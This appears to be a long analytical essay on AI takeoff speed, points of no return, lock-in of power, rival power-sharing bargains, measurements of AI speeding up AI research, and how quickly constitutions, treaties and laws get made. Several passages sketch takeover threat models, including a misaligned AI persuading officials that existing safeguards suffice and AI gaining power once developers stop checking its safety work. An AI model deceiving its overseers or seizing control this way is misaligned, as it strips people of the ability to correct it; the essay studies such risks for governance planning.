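An institution with a response time of 18 months could act in time only in the two slow cases. But nobody has such an index or knows the level at which recovery becomes impossible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armed forces might not detect small losses of control until they had already ceded authority, and calls for research on ways to detect the trend earlier.

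Without a way to measure how much control they still have, people might learn that the window had closed only when they tried to use their authority. In one of Christiano's examples, military leaders issue an order and find that it is ignored, and their attempts to respond run into the same problem. Governments could test for this loss of control earlier by switching off an AI system for a week and seeing whether officials can do its work. Success would show that people could take back that service, though perhaps not all such services at once.

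## The case that the important decisions come before the takeoff

The decisions that determine how a takeoff ends might come before it begins, while the economy still looks normal and AI is still well below human ability at most work. The length of the takeoff would then be a poor guide to when people can still act, because most of their chances could be gone before rapid growth was visible.

### The point of no return

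Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), argues that people should plan around the point of no return, after which they can do little to reduce the risks from AI. It could come years before any AI controlled the world, and he gives three examples:

- A developer has a superhuman AI that it keeps isolated, but nobody knows how to align it. Other developers will soon build and release their own, and there isn't enough time to convince them of the danger. Conquering the world might still take the AI years, but nobody can stop it.
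- Weak, specialised AI systems spread through the economy and start a slow takeoff. Capabilities improve faster than safety methods, and so much money depends on AI that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow it down.
- AI isn't very capable except at persuasion, but rival factions use it so heavily that public debate breaks down, and governments can no longer take the risks seriously.

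Only the isolated superhuman AI requires a takeoff to have already happened. Public debate could break down before one starts. The two political examples may not be final, though, since a serious accident could change many minds about slowing AI down.

Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, adds that an AI with harmful aims could pass this point without an army, just by convincing officials that the existing safeguards worked and that the people asking for more were paranoid. Many respected people would probably be saying so already.

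He also describes two cases in which economic growth is misleading. In one, a government builds an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, which is too expensive to transform the economy quickly, but the AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. World output later doubles in four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test, although people lost their chance near the start. In the other, weaker AI alarms everyone for years and causes several small failures, but new products take so long to spread that growth later jumps from 3 per cent to 300 per cent a year. This takeoff counts as fast by the same test, although people had plenty of warning.

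Kokotajlo would judge takeoff speed by conditions in the "crucial period" before the first major potential point of no return. He asks whether small failures give warning, how varied the AI systems are, how worried people are, how many projects are close to the lead, and how strange the world has become. These conditions matter more directly to a lock-in window than economic output does, but they are hard to use in advance because nobody can identify the crucial period without knowing when the point of no return will come.

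A critic commenting on Kokotajlo's 2020 post objected that people lose influence gradually, not on a particular day. The post had mentioned that people might lose control gradually, but the critic thought Kokotajlo treated this as an afterthought. The critic compared the problem to catching a falling ball in a net. When it becomes too late depends on the net's strength, since a net that can absorb twice the momentum can catch the ball after it has fallen for twice as long. On this view, people lost a little influence over AI when OpenAI was founded, and some as early as 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment. Kokotajlo replied that he defines the point when it becomes too late relative to a particular group and the influence it has now.

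The critic is right that there is probably no single date when lock-in happens, but the case that the important decisions come before the takeoff doesn't depend on one. Suppose people's influence over some arrangement falls from 100 points to 40 before the takeoff and from 40 to 10 during it. Two thirds of the loss comes before the takeoff, even if no single day accounts for much of it.

*What's going on with 'crunch time'?* (2023) suggests thinking of the decisions that affect the outcome as a distribution over time, with some mattering more or being easier to influence than others. They might fall within a single day or five years, form several clusters, or decline in importance as people lose power. The most important ones might already have passed. The pattern may also differ between government officials and people in AI laboratories, and a laboratory could be the only group that knows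 a critical period has begun.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A short hold on power can also close a lock-in window. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes lock-in escape velocity, in which leaders use 10 years of secure power to gain another 20, and then 40. He concludes that the point of no return could come well before the technology for lasting control exists.

The sequence works only if each hold on power is likely enough to secure the next. If q₁ is the chance that the first hold fails to secure the second, q₂ the chance that the second fails to secure the third, and so on, then:

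chance that the chain never breaks = (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × (1 − q₃) × …

This is above zero only if no single failure is certain and the chances of failure shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. The table assumes that the leaders already have their first 10 years and that each hold lasts twice as long as the one before. The first five holds then total 310 years, and the first ten total 10,230 years.

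| Chance of failing to secure the next hold | Reach the fifth hold | Reach the tenth hold | Rule for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 66% | 39% | 0% |
| 30% every time | 24% | 4% | 0% |
| 10% at first, halving each time | 82% | 81% | 81% |
| 30% at first, halving each time | 53% | 51% | 51% |

Even a constant 10 per cent risk overstates the leaders' chances, because it makes a hold of 40 years no riskier than one of 10. If the risk were 10 per cent in every decade, their chance of lasting 310 years would be about 4 per cent. One weak stage can also sharply reduce their chances. If eight of the first nine transitions each had a 99 per cent chance of success but a rival's new weapon cut the chance for the other to 20 per cent, the leaders would have only an 18 per cent chance of reaching the tenth hold.

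There are reasons to expect later holds to be safer. MacAskill points out that advanced forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes, and that once people had discovered nearly everything, few inventions would be left to upset their rule. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue, also for Forethought, that institutions based on AGI could very probably pursue fixed values for at least millions of years. If so, leaders need to stay in power only until they can build such an institution, which might take just one or two transitions. If they had a 10 per cent risk of losing power at each transition, they would have an 81 per cent chance of getting through two.

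If the risks fall this quickly, most of the uncertainty disappears early. When the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves at each transition, leaders with ten secure years already have an 81 per cent chance of ruling for ever, and passing the next two transitions raises it only to 90 and then 95 per cent. If nobody knew beforehand which of many factions would take power, uncertainty would fall most when one of them did.

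Control can deepen as well as last longer. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill describes a group that at first only keeps itself in office and later fixes particular laws or values, perhaps without a long-term plan. The same process could benefit people if a short commitment gave them time to agree on a longer one.

MacAskill suggests that the framers of the US Constitution may already have done something like this. Some of their liberal values have survived for over 250 years, and would last far longer if the United States won the race to superintelligence and built those values into AI-run institutions. But many other constitutions have failed, so one that survived is weak evidence of how often early values persist. The US Constitution also took a civil war and many amendments to get this far.

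### Opportunities that close early

Some opportunities close early even if nobody has started to entrench power. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse say one reason is that early decisions set precedents. For example, current rules on autonomous weapons could affect how many drones countries build during a takeoff. They also expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years with little change.

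The fact that a space treaty has held for sixty years is weak evidence that it would survive a takeoff, because hardly anyone could have profited from breaking it during that time. A country that could suddenly mine asteroids on a huge scale would have much more reason to ignore it. But a clear rule could help, because other countries would be more likely to intervene against an obvious violation while they were still strong enough to stop it.

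Some preparations also take years, and even superintelligent AI might not speed them up much. MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples include creating new treaties and institutions and educating decision-makers. A minister who has never considered whether AI systems should have property rights may not learn enough about the question during a crisis. Officials may also need new procurement rules, secure systems and training before they can use the best AI for sensitive work.

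Elections and corporate appointments made before a short takeoff may also determine who is in charge throughout it. One leader might use superintelligence to benefit everyone, while another might use it to stay in power or impose an ideology. Voters and company boards can choose between such leaders only if an election or appointment comes up before the takeoff, and even then they may not know how candidates would behave with far more power.

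AI researchers have influence because companies need them. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a "union of concerned computer scientists" whose members would refuse to work for companies or governments that crossed agreed red lines. Once AI can do machine-learning research, a strike would do an employer much less harm. This opportunity could close before the public sees any change, because researchers could lose their bargaining power while the new systems were still inside the laboratory.

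### Bargains before anyone knows who will win

Rivals may be able to agree to share power only while each could still lose. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the United States and China promising that whichever wins the race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They argue that a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources is worth more to a country than a 20 per cent chance of controlling everything.

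Both options give the country 20 per cent on average, so the argument depends on each extra percentage point being worth less than the one before. Suppose the country values a share s at √s, with everything worth 1. A guaranteed 20 per cent is then worth about 0.45, and a 20 per cent chance of everything is worth 0.2. The country would prefer any guaranteed share above 4 per cent to the gamble, since √0.04 is 0.2.

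Its rival has an 80 per cent chance of winning everything, which is worth 0.8. This equals the value of a guaranteed 64 per cent, so the rival would give up as much as 36 per cent to avoid the gamble. Any deal that gives the weaker side between 4 and 36 per cent is therefore better for both. The range shrinks as the winner becomes clearer:

| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least the weaker side would accept | Most the stronger side would give |
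|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 80% | 4% | 36% |
| 95% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Once the winner is certain, it no longer has a reason to share anything as protection against losing. The same can happen within a country. Nearly everyone in the United States might now support rules to stop a tiny group from taking complete control of the government, but people who come to expect that power will have more reason to resist the rules and more ability to block them.

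The bargain fails if a government values every extra share equally, because a guaranteed 20 per cent is then worth no more than the gamble. A government that wants dominance for its own sake might even prefer the gamble. Rivals may also disagree about the odds. If each thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning, each will demand at least 64 per cent, which adds up to more than there is to divide.

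Enforcement is probably the greater problem. The winner would have to keep its promise after gaining the power to break it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that such commitments are very hard to make credible, though they think AI could help. The two sides might need to divide control of computer chips or weapons before the race ended, and that would take time.

A slower takeoff doesn't necessarily leave more time for such a bargain. If one country pulled steadily ahead over ten years, its victory might look nearly certain by the third year. A fast takeoff between equals could leave the result open until the last few weeks, when there would be little time to negotiate.

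### Leaving problems to later AI

One objection to this early preparation is that most of these problems will arise only after superintelligence exists. If the AI is misaligned, it will take over and the preparations will be useless, whereas an aligned AI can solve the problems better than people can today. On this view, only alignment needs work now.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, searching by hand for new drug candidates brings little lasting benefit. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that changes people's preferences, because both will probably arrive late. They still want a few people to build expertise in these areas.

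Leaving a problem for more capable AI to solve fails if the problem arrives first. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to make a human seizure of power possible before AI could take over by itself, because people who already have money, troops or office need less help from AI. If a faction succeeds, a later superintelligence can't simply restore the old balance of power, since the faction will control it. This reasoning is convincing as long as opponents don't have equally good AI to defend themselves with.

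In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already have public plans to use AI for more of their safety work as it improves. Checking everything the AI does would slow developers down, but if they stop checking, they may give it the power to take over.

*We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* considers using human-level AI to help with the world's main problems and then pausing before superintelligence. The AI would have to be aligned well enough, refuse unethical requests and be impossible to trick into ignoring its safeguards. People would also have to stop development before an intelligence explosion, so they would need to start preparing for a pause now. The plan would let people leave some early work to later AI, but only if they did this other work early.

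How much AI advisers help also depends on choices people make before the takeoff. An adviser could be built to flatter a president or to question the president's assumptions, and it could be available to the public or only to a few leaders. If the first advisers tell rulers what they want to hear, better reasoning may only help those rulers justify what they already want to do.

### Takeoff speed and the last useful starting date

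Speed still matters for opportunities that close during the takeoff, because it determines how late people can start. Suppose an opportunity closes halfway through a takeoff of length L, and an institution takes time R to respond. The institution must start no later than L/2 − R after the takeoff begins. If R is greater than L/2, it must start before the takeoff begins.

| Length of takeoff | Response time of 6 months | 18 months | 36 months |
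|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months | Start by month 24 | Start by month 12 | Start 6 months before takeoff |
| 18 months | Start by month 3 | Start 9 months before | Start 27 months before |
| 6 months | Start 3 months before | Start 15 months before | Start 33 months before |

Shortening the takeoff from 60 months to 6 makes each deadline 27 months earlier. An institution that needs 6 months to respond can still wait for the takeoff to begin in two of the three cases, while one that needs 36 months can't wait in any. But however short the takeoff is, the deadline is never more than one response time before the takeoff begins.

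A faster takeoff also makes it riskier to rely on help from later AI. Suppose useful AI advisers arrive a third of the way through a takeoff, and a faction could use AI to seize power halfway through. In a 60-month takeoff, the government has 10 months to use the advisers to prevent this, but in a 6-month takeoff it has only one. If officials need 6 months to approve the advisers for secret work, the advisers can help in time only in the 60-month takeoff.

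If an opportunity closes before the takeoff begins, the length of the takeoff does not affect the deadline. A country that wants to influence a weapons treaty due for signature next year has the same deadline whether the takeoff later lasts six months or twenty years.

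## Evidence on how fast and how continuous the takeoff will be

AI systems already do part of the work of improving AI, and the length of the takeoff depends largely on how much that work contributes to further progress. If each advance brings the next one sooner, without extra researchers or computing power, AI could go from human level to far beyond it within months. If AI's help only makes up for ideas getting harder to find, the same change could take many years.

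### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep speeding up even if outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, stayed fixed. They track algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Better algorithms affect the pace of further discovery through two feedback loops. They make the next discoveries easier or harder to find, and they produce more capable models, which help with the research.

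The strength of each loop is the percentage by which the rate of discovery changes when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. Progress sustains its own acceleration when:

(efficiency → discovery) + (efficiency → capability) × (capability → discovery) > 1

If the sum is below 1, growth slows unless people keep adding inputs. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. In industries from farming to semiconductors, the first loop alone contributes well under 1, so the case for a fast takeoff depends on the second.

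Passing the threshold would not by itself make takeoff happen within weeks. Suppose efficiency is tripling every year when outside inputs stop growing. The growth rate would then take about four and a half years to double if the sum stays at 1.1, or about 11 months if it stays at 1.5.

To estimate how close AI is to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. One point is the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. They assume that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, and that tripling efficiency adds about seven points of capability. On these assumptions, acceleration sustains itself if each point raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent, enough for seven points to roughly triple it.

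Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain in productivity is about 9 per cent for each point of improvement in the models. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero, and a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is increasing.

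Small changes to the inputs can reverse the result. In one cited estimate, efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 per cent. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17 per cent, above the original threshold. But if engineers were only twice as productive, the average would be about 4 per cent, well below both thresholds. The calculation is therefore weak evidence that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining. It also leaves out a slower loop, in which more capable AI earns more money, which its developers spend on chips and data.

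### Narrow and broad capability

The research loop requires only that AI get better at improving algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call this narrow capability and distinguish it from broad capability, which raises output across the economy. Narrow capability could accelerate without broad capability doing the same, because it is much easier to check whether a program runs faster than whether a company has chosen a good strategy.

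Broad capability can accelerate too only if enough of each algorithmic improvement carries over to other work. Suppose the two loops add up to 1.2, but the effect of efficiency on broad capability weakens by 0.3 per cent for every 1 per cent gain in efficiency. The sum for broad capability is then 0.9, so its growth slows while narrow progress accelerates.

Even narrow acceleration might be temporary. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient would raise overall efficiency by about 80 per cent, and eliminating its cost entirely would only double it. Some methods also have natural limits. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

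### What recent measurements show

A rising score might jump once and return to its old rate of growth, shift to a faster but steady rate, or keep speeding up. Self-sustaining acceleration would make the score keep speeding up, although over a few months this could look much like a faster steady rate.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes on tasks that the model completes with 50% reliability. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. If this trend continued, time horizons would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in about 22 months, compared with about 43 months at METR's earlier estimate of a seven-month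 doubling time.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had already estimated about the same rate, up from about threefold annual growth before 2024. Growth is therefore faster than it was before 2024, but it didn't speed up again during 2026. The analysis projected that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning, in which models learn from trial and error, took up a larger share of computing budgets. That slowdown hadn't appeared by November.

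METR's time horizon tasks mostly have checkable answers, so they are better evidence of narrow capability than of general capability. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

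The steepest recent change is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses loss figures for 13 OpenAI models, tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast.

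gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues for a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up this backlog. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the loss should keep falling quickly or fall even faster. Results from a few more models could help distinguish these explanations.

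Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. It doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Broader measures show no matching break in 2026. METR's tentative explanation for this mismatch is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

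The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, roughly twice the earlier rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates this acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of its four measures, in which models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 an ECI score of 174, five points above the previous record. That is about four months of progress at the recent rate, so this was a small jump at most.

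The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that the estimate was 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports these conclusions.

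Reinforcement learning could explain some of the change instead. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed once, in 2024, and Anthropic's once, in late 2025. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale training in reasoning later than OpenAI did. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) finds that Anthropic's scores also fit a jump with its Mythos model, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before.

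| Measurement | What it tracks | Shape so far |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizons | Length of software tasks that models can complete | Steeper since about 2024, steady in 2026 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Prediction of OpenAI's code before later training | About seven times as steep since February 2026 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Results on many benchmarks | About twice as steep since 2024 |
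| Anthropic's version of the index | Anthropic's public and internal models | About twice as steep since late 2025, perhaps with a jump |

Together, these measurements favour fast and mostly continuous growth. They show that progress has sped up, but a few steeper trend lines are not enough to show that it will keep speeding up by itself.

Growth that is continuous inside a company can look discontinuous from outside. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could infer a single step, whereas someone who also saw its internal models could see the acceleration. If ability doubled every 3.6 months but a company released a model only every six months, the public would see it roughly triple at each release.

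### How often technologies jump

Large jumps are uncommon in the history of technology. *Discontinuous progress in history* (AI Impacts, 2020) examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each produced a sudden jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. They include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, and a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, but the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to have them, so the share for technology in general is probably lower.

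On average, each trend had about one large jump per thousand years. At that rate, a single measure of AI ability would have about a 1 per cent chance of a large jump in a decade. But AI has many separate abilities. If 100 of them each had that chance independently, there would be about a 63 per cent chance of at least one large jump in a decade. A sudden jump in one ability, such as hacking or persuasion, is therefore much more likely than a jump in all of them at once.

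The survey provides less evidence about smaller jumps, which could matter a great deal in a field moving this quickly. A jump worth two years of recent progress would be far smaller than a century's worth, but it could still leave a government with rules written for much weaker systems. The base rate also comes from technologies that people improved, none of which could do research on itself.

### Forecasts of how long takeoff will last

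In 2023, Davidson gave a 10 per cent chance that the takeoff, by his 20-to-100-per-cent measure, would last less than three months, a 25 per cent chance of less than a year, 50 per cent of less than three years and 80 per cent of less than ten years. These estimates depended heavily on how much computing power human-level AI would need. With a much lower requirement, his chance of a takeoff shorter than a year rose to 40 per cent.

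Large surveys of AI researchers suggested a much slower transition. Sarma and colleagues cite one whose median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The 69-year gap partly reflects the difference between being able to do a job and replacing the people who do it. Changing the wording of the questions can also shift such estimates by 10 to 15 years.

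More recent forecasts are shorter. The AI Futures Project, for example, forecasts 18 months from the Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. In the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the forecasters think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately and substantially slow development. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happen in 2027, they will be less than a year apart.

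The main evidence for this update is METR's work at Anthropic, so it isn't independent confirmation of METR's findings. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious about the same evidence. He finds it strongly persuasive that AI will automate AI research soon, but only moderately persuasive that progress will then keep accelerating. Research has roughly doubled in speed without a matching acceleration in computing power, which counts against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any large speedup. Such a shortage could still slow research later.

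Davidson adds that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress did not keep accelerating after that. Three years of progress at the old rate would then take 12 to 18 months, so a government could face a fast takeoff even if the acceleration never became self-sustaining.

### Slower change outside the laboratories

In November 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that, under governments' stated policies, data centres would double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* attributes the limits on growth to delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can now support. Cunningham and colleagues also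 mention local opposition, which led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Doubling in five years is growth of about 15 per cent a year, far slower than the growth in time horizons. Electricity limits how many chips developers can run, but better chips and algorithms get more out of the same power. A shortage would slow capability growth much more if new algorithms needed ever-larger training runs to work, and there is some evidence that they do. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year in the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold in small ones.

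AI can speed up a task much more than it increases the output of finished products, as has happened in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. One simple explanation is that writing code is only part of making a product. If coding took 36 per cent of the work and became 2.8 times as fast while everything else stayed the same, releases would rise by 30 per cent. Even instantaneous coding would raise them by only 56 per cent unless AI also sped up design, testing and approval.

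Experiments can't always go faster either. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models an agent that chooses which hypothesis to test next:

chance of choosing a productive test = β + (1 − β) × r

β is how often the agent can identify the best hypothesis, and r is the share of hypotheses that are productive. The rest of the time, it picks at random. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with a β of 0.9 chooses well 91 per cent of the time, while one with a β of 0.1 does so 19 per cent of the time. The better agent makes progress 4.8 times as fast. However rare productive hypotheses are, its advantage can never exceed ninefold, the ratio of the two βs.

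A better agent wastes fewer tests, but each test still takes just as long. In Luuk's simulations, even a perfect agent needed 902 units of time when a test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when a test took one. Most of this gap follows from the assumed length of the tests. The simulated agent also tests one hypothesis at a time, whereas a real company could run thousands of experiments at once or replace some with computer simulations. The result is most convincing for work that nobody can hurry or simulate, such as finding out whether a drug is safe after two years of use.

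On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes a view in which physical limits set the pace of takeoff. AI progress might speed up sharply only once machines could also do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI needs. Even on this view, the world would go from automated science to something unrecognisable within years.

Business data are mixed. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. But leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

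Much of this apparent acceleration comes from the faster-growing company becoming the larger one. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. If one company with 90 per cent of revenue grows 3.5-fold every year and another with 10 per cent grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. The effects of AI on the economy are growing quickly from a small base, but revenue alone doesn't show that an impact takeoff has begun.

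### Likely combinations and their windows

The evidence best supports a fast, mostly continuous takeoff in AI capabilities, with a slower takeoff in their impact. In 2023, Davidson guessed that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. If AI did what its developers intended, Davidson guessed it would take about ten years to go from actually doing 20 per cent of these tasks to doing over 95 per cent. Capability forecasts have since become shorter, but building factories and power grids and running clinical trials have not sped up nearly as much.

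| Capability | Impact | Support from current evidence | Likely windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Slow | Strongest | Short and overlapping in laboratories and software, longer where change needs factories or wide adoption |
| Fast | Fast | Plausible if broad capability accelerates and AI speeds up construction and adoption | Most windows are short and many merge |
| Slow | Slow | Plausible if the recent acceleration is a growth spurt or computing power becomes scarce | More separate windows, with time to learn between them |
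| Slow | Fast | Weaker, but possible if organisations quickly adopt AI that already exists | Short windows for employers and governments, longer ones for AI safety research |

If the capability takeoff took 18 months and adoption took ten years, an institution that takes 18 months to respond could act once on questions about the most powerful models, and six times in succession on how hospitals, courts and employers used them. Decisions about who may command or copy the models would therefore be urgent, while many rules about jobs, robots and energy could wait until there was some experience to draw on.

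Some institutions would be exposed even if AI's average impact grew slowly, because attackers don't have to wait for others to adopt AI. If progress accelerated in only a few fields, programming would probably be one of them. That would perhaps also speed up hacking, which doesn't require new factories. The windows for protecting elections, military networks and AI models could then close years before AI had much effect on economic growth.

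## Whether institutions can decide quickly enough

A two-year window gives a company plenty of time to make a decision but is short for negotiating a treaty. Much of the difference comes from how many people have to agree and how long they want the result to last. The time it took to agree on past constitutions, treaties and laws gives a rough idea of how large the difference is.

### Constitutions and treaties

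Most countries write their constitutions within a year or so. Ginsburg, Elkins and Blount (2009), in *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?*, took a random sample of 150 of the 806 national constitutions since 1789 and found start and end dates for 148. The process took 16 months on average, with a median of 10 months and a standard deviation of 22 months. The shortest took 15 days, under Romania's royal dictatorship in 1938, and the longest took 17 years, under Myanmar's military government, which adopted its constitution in 2008.

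A few very long cases pull the average up. A lognormal distribution often suits lopsided data like these, and one with the same mean and standard deviation has a median of 9.4 months, close to the actual median. In that distribution, about a third of constitutions take less than 6 months, three quarters less than 18 months and nine tenths less than three years.

These times understate how long it takes to settle a constitutional question. The count usually starts with an official announcement, or with the election or first meeting of the people who will write the text, so it leaves out any earlier years of argument. The sample also leaves out failed attempts. And only half of constitutions survive for more than nine years, as Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions*.

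Agreements between countries tend to take longer. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose timed 88 regional trade agreements from the announcement of talks to the deal. They took 28 months on average, with wide variation. In the global trade rounds, 23 countries reached the first deal in 6 months in 1947, but the Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, took 123 countries 91 months. The next round, Doha, was still unfinished after 123 months when Moser and Rose wrote.

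Their statistical model estimates the chance that unfinished trade talks will conclude at any given moment. Doubling the number of countries cuts that chance by 36 per cent, and the chance is half as high for talks between countries from different regions as for talks within one region. If the chance stayed constant over time, talks among sixteen countries would take nearly four times as long as talks between two. Talks between the United States and China would benefit from having only two parties, though a trade deal is a loose guide to an agreement on which each side's security depends.

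Arms control is a closer comparison. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, examined ten arms control treaties, nine of which have a known year of formal proposal:

| Treaty | Formal proposal | Text adopted | In force | Proposal to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | 1963 | 1963 | 1963 | Under 1 year |
| Outer Space | 1966 | 1967 | 1967 | Just over 1 year |
| Mine Ban | 1996 | 1997 | 1999 | Just over 2 years |
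| Cluster Munitions | 2007 | 2008 | 2010 | About 3½ years |
| Biological Weapons | 1969 | 1972 | 1975 | Nearly 6 years |
| Arms Trade | 2006 | 2013 | 2014 | About 8 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation | 1961 | 1968 | 1970 | About 8 years |
| Chemical Weapons | 1968 | 1992 | 1997 | About 29 years |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | 1993 | 1996 | Not yet | – |

Bennett chose these treaties partly because many states had ratified and obeyed them, so failed negotiations are missing here too. The shortest times are also misleading because diplomats had usually worked on definitions and inspection methods for years before anyone made a formal proposal. Countries had been discussing a ban on nuclear tests since the 1950s, for example.

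A treaty on AI would probably take longer to conclude than most. Bennett finds that states struggle to control technologies whose civilian and military uses are hard to separate, because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal too much other sensitive information. The same data centre could train a medical model one month and a military model the next.

### AI laws and the autonomous weapons talks

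The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 months later, and legislators then added rules for general-purpose models. The Act came into force in August 2024, 39 months after the proposal, and its duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, were due to apply from August 2026. Six days before they were due to apply, an amendment postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Those duties will therefore apply 79 and 87 months after the Commission proposed the Act.

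The amendment came into force only eight months after it was proposed. It also banned apps that produce fake nude images of real people, starting in December 2026. The EU could therefore postpone some duties and add a narrow ban in about a year, but it needs more than six years to put a full system of duties into effect.

*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed experts on European AI policy about whether the Act's approach of regulating by level of risk would be future-proof. About 34 per cent thought this likely, 24 per cent thought it unlikely, and 43 per cent were neutral.

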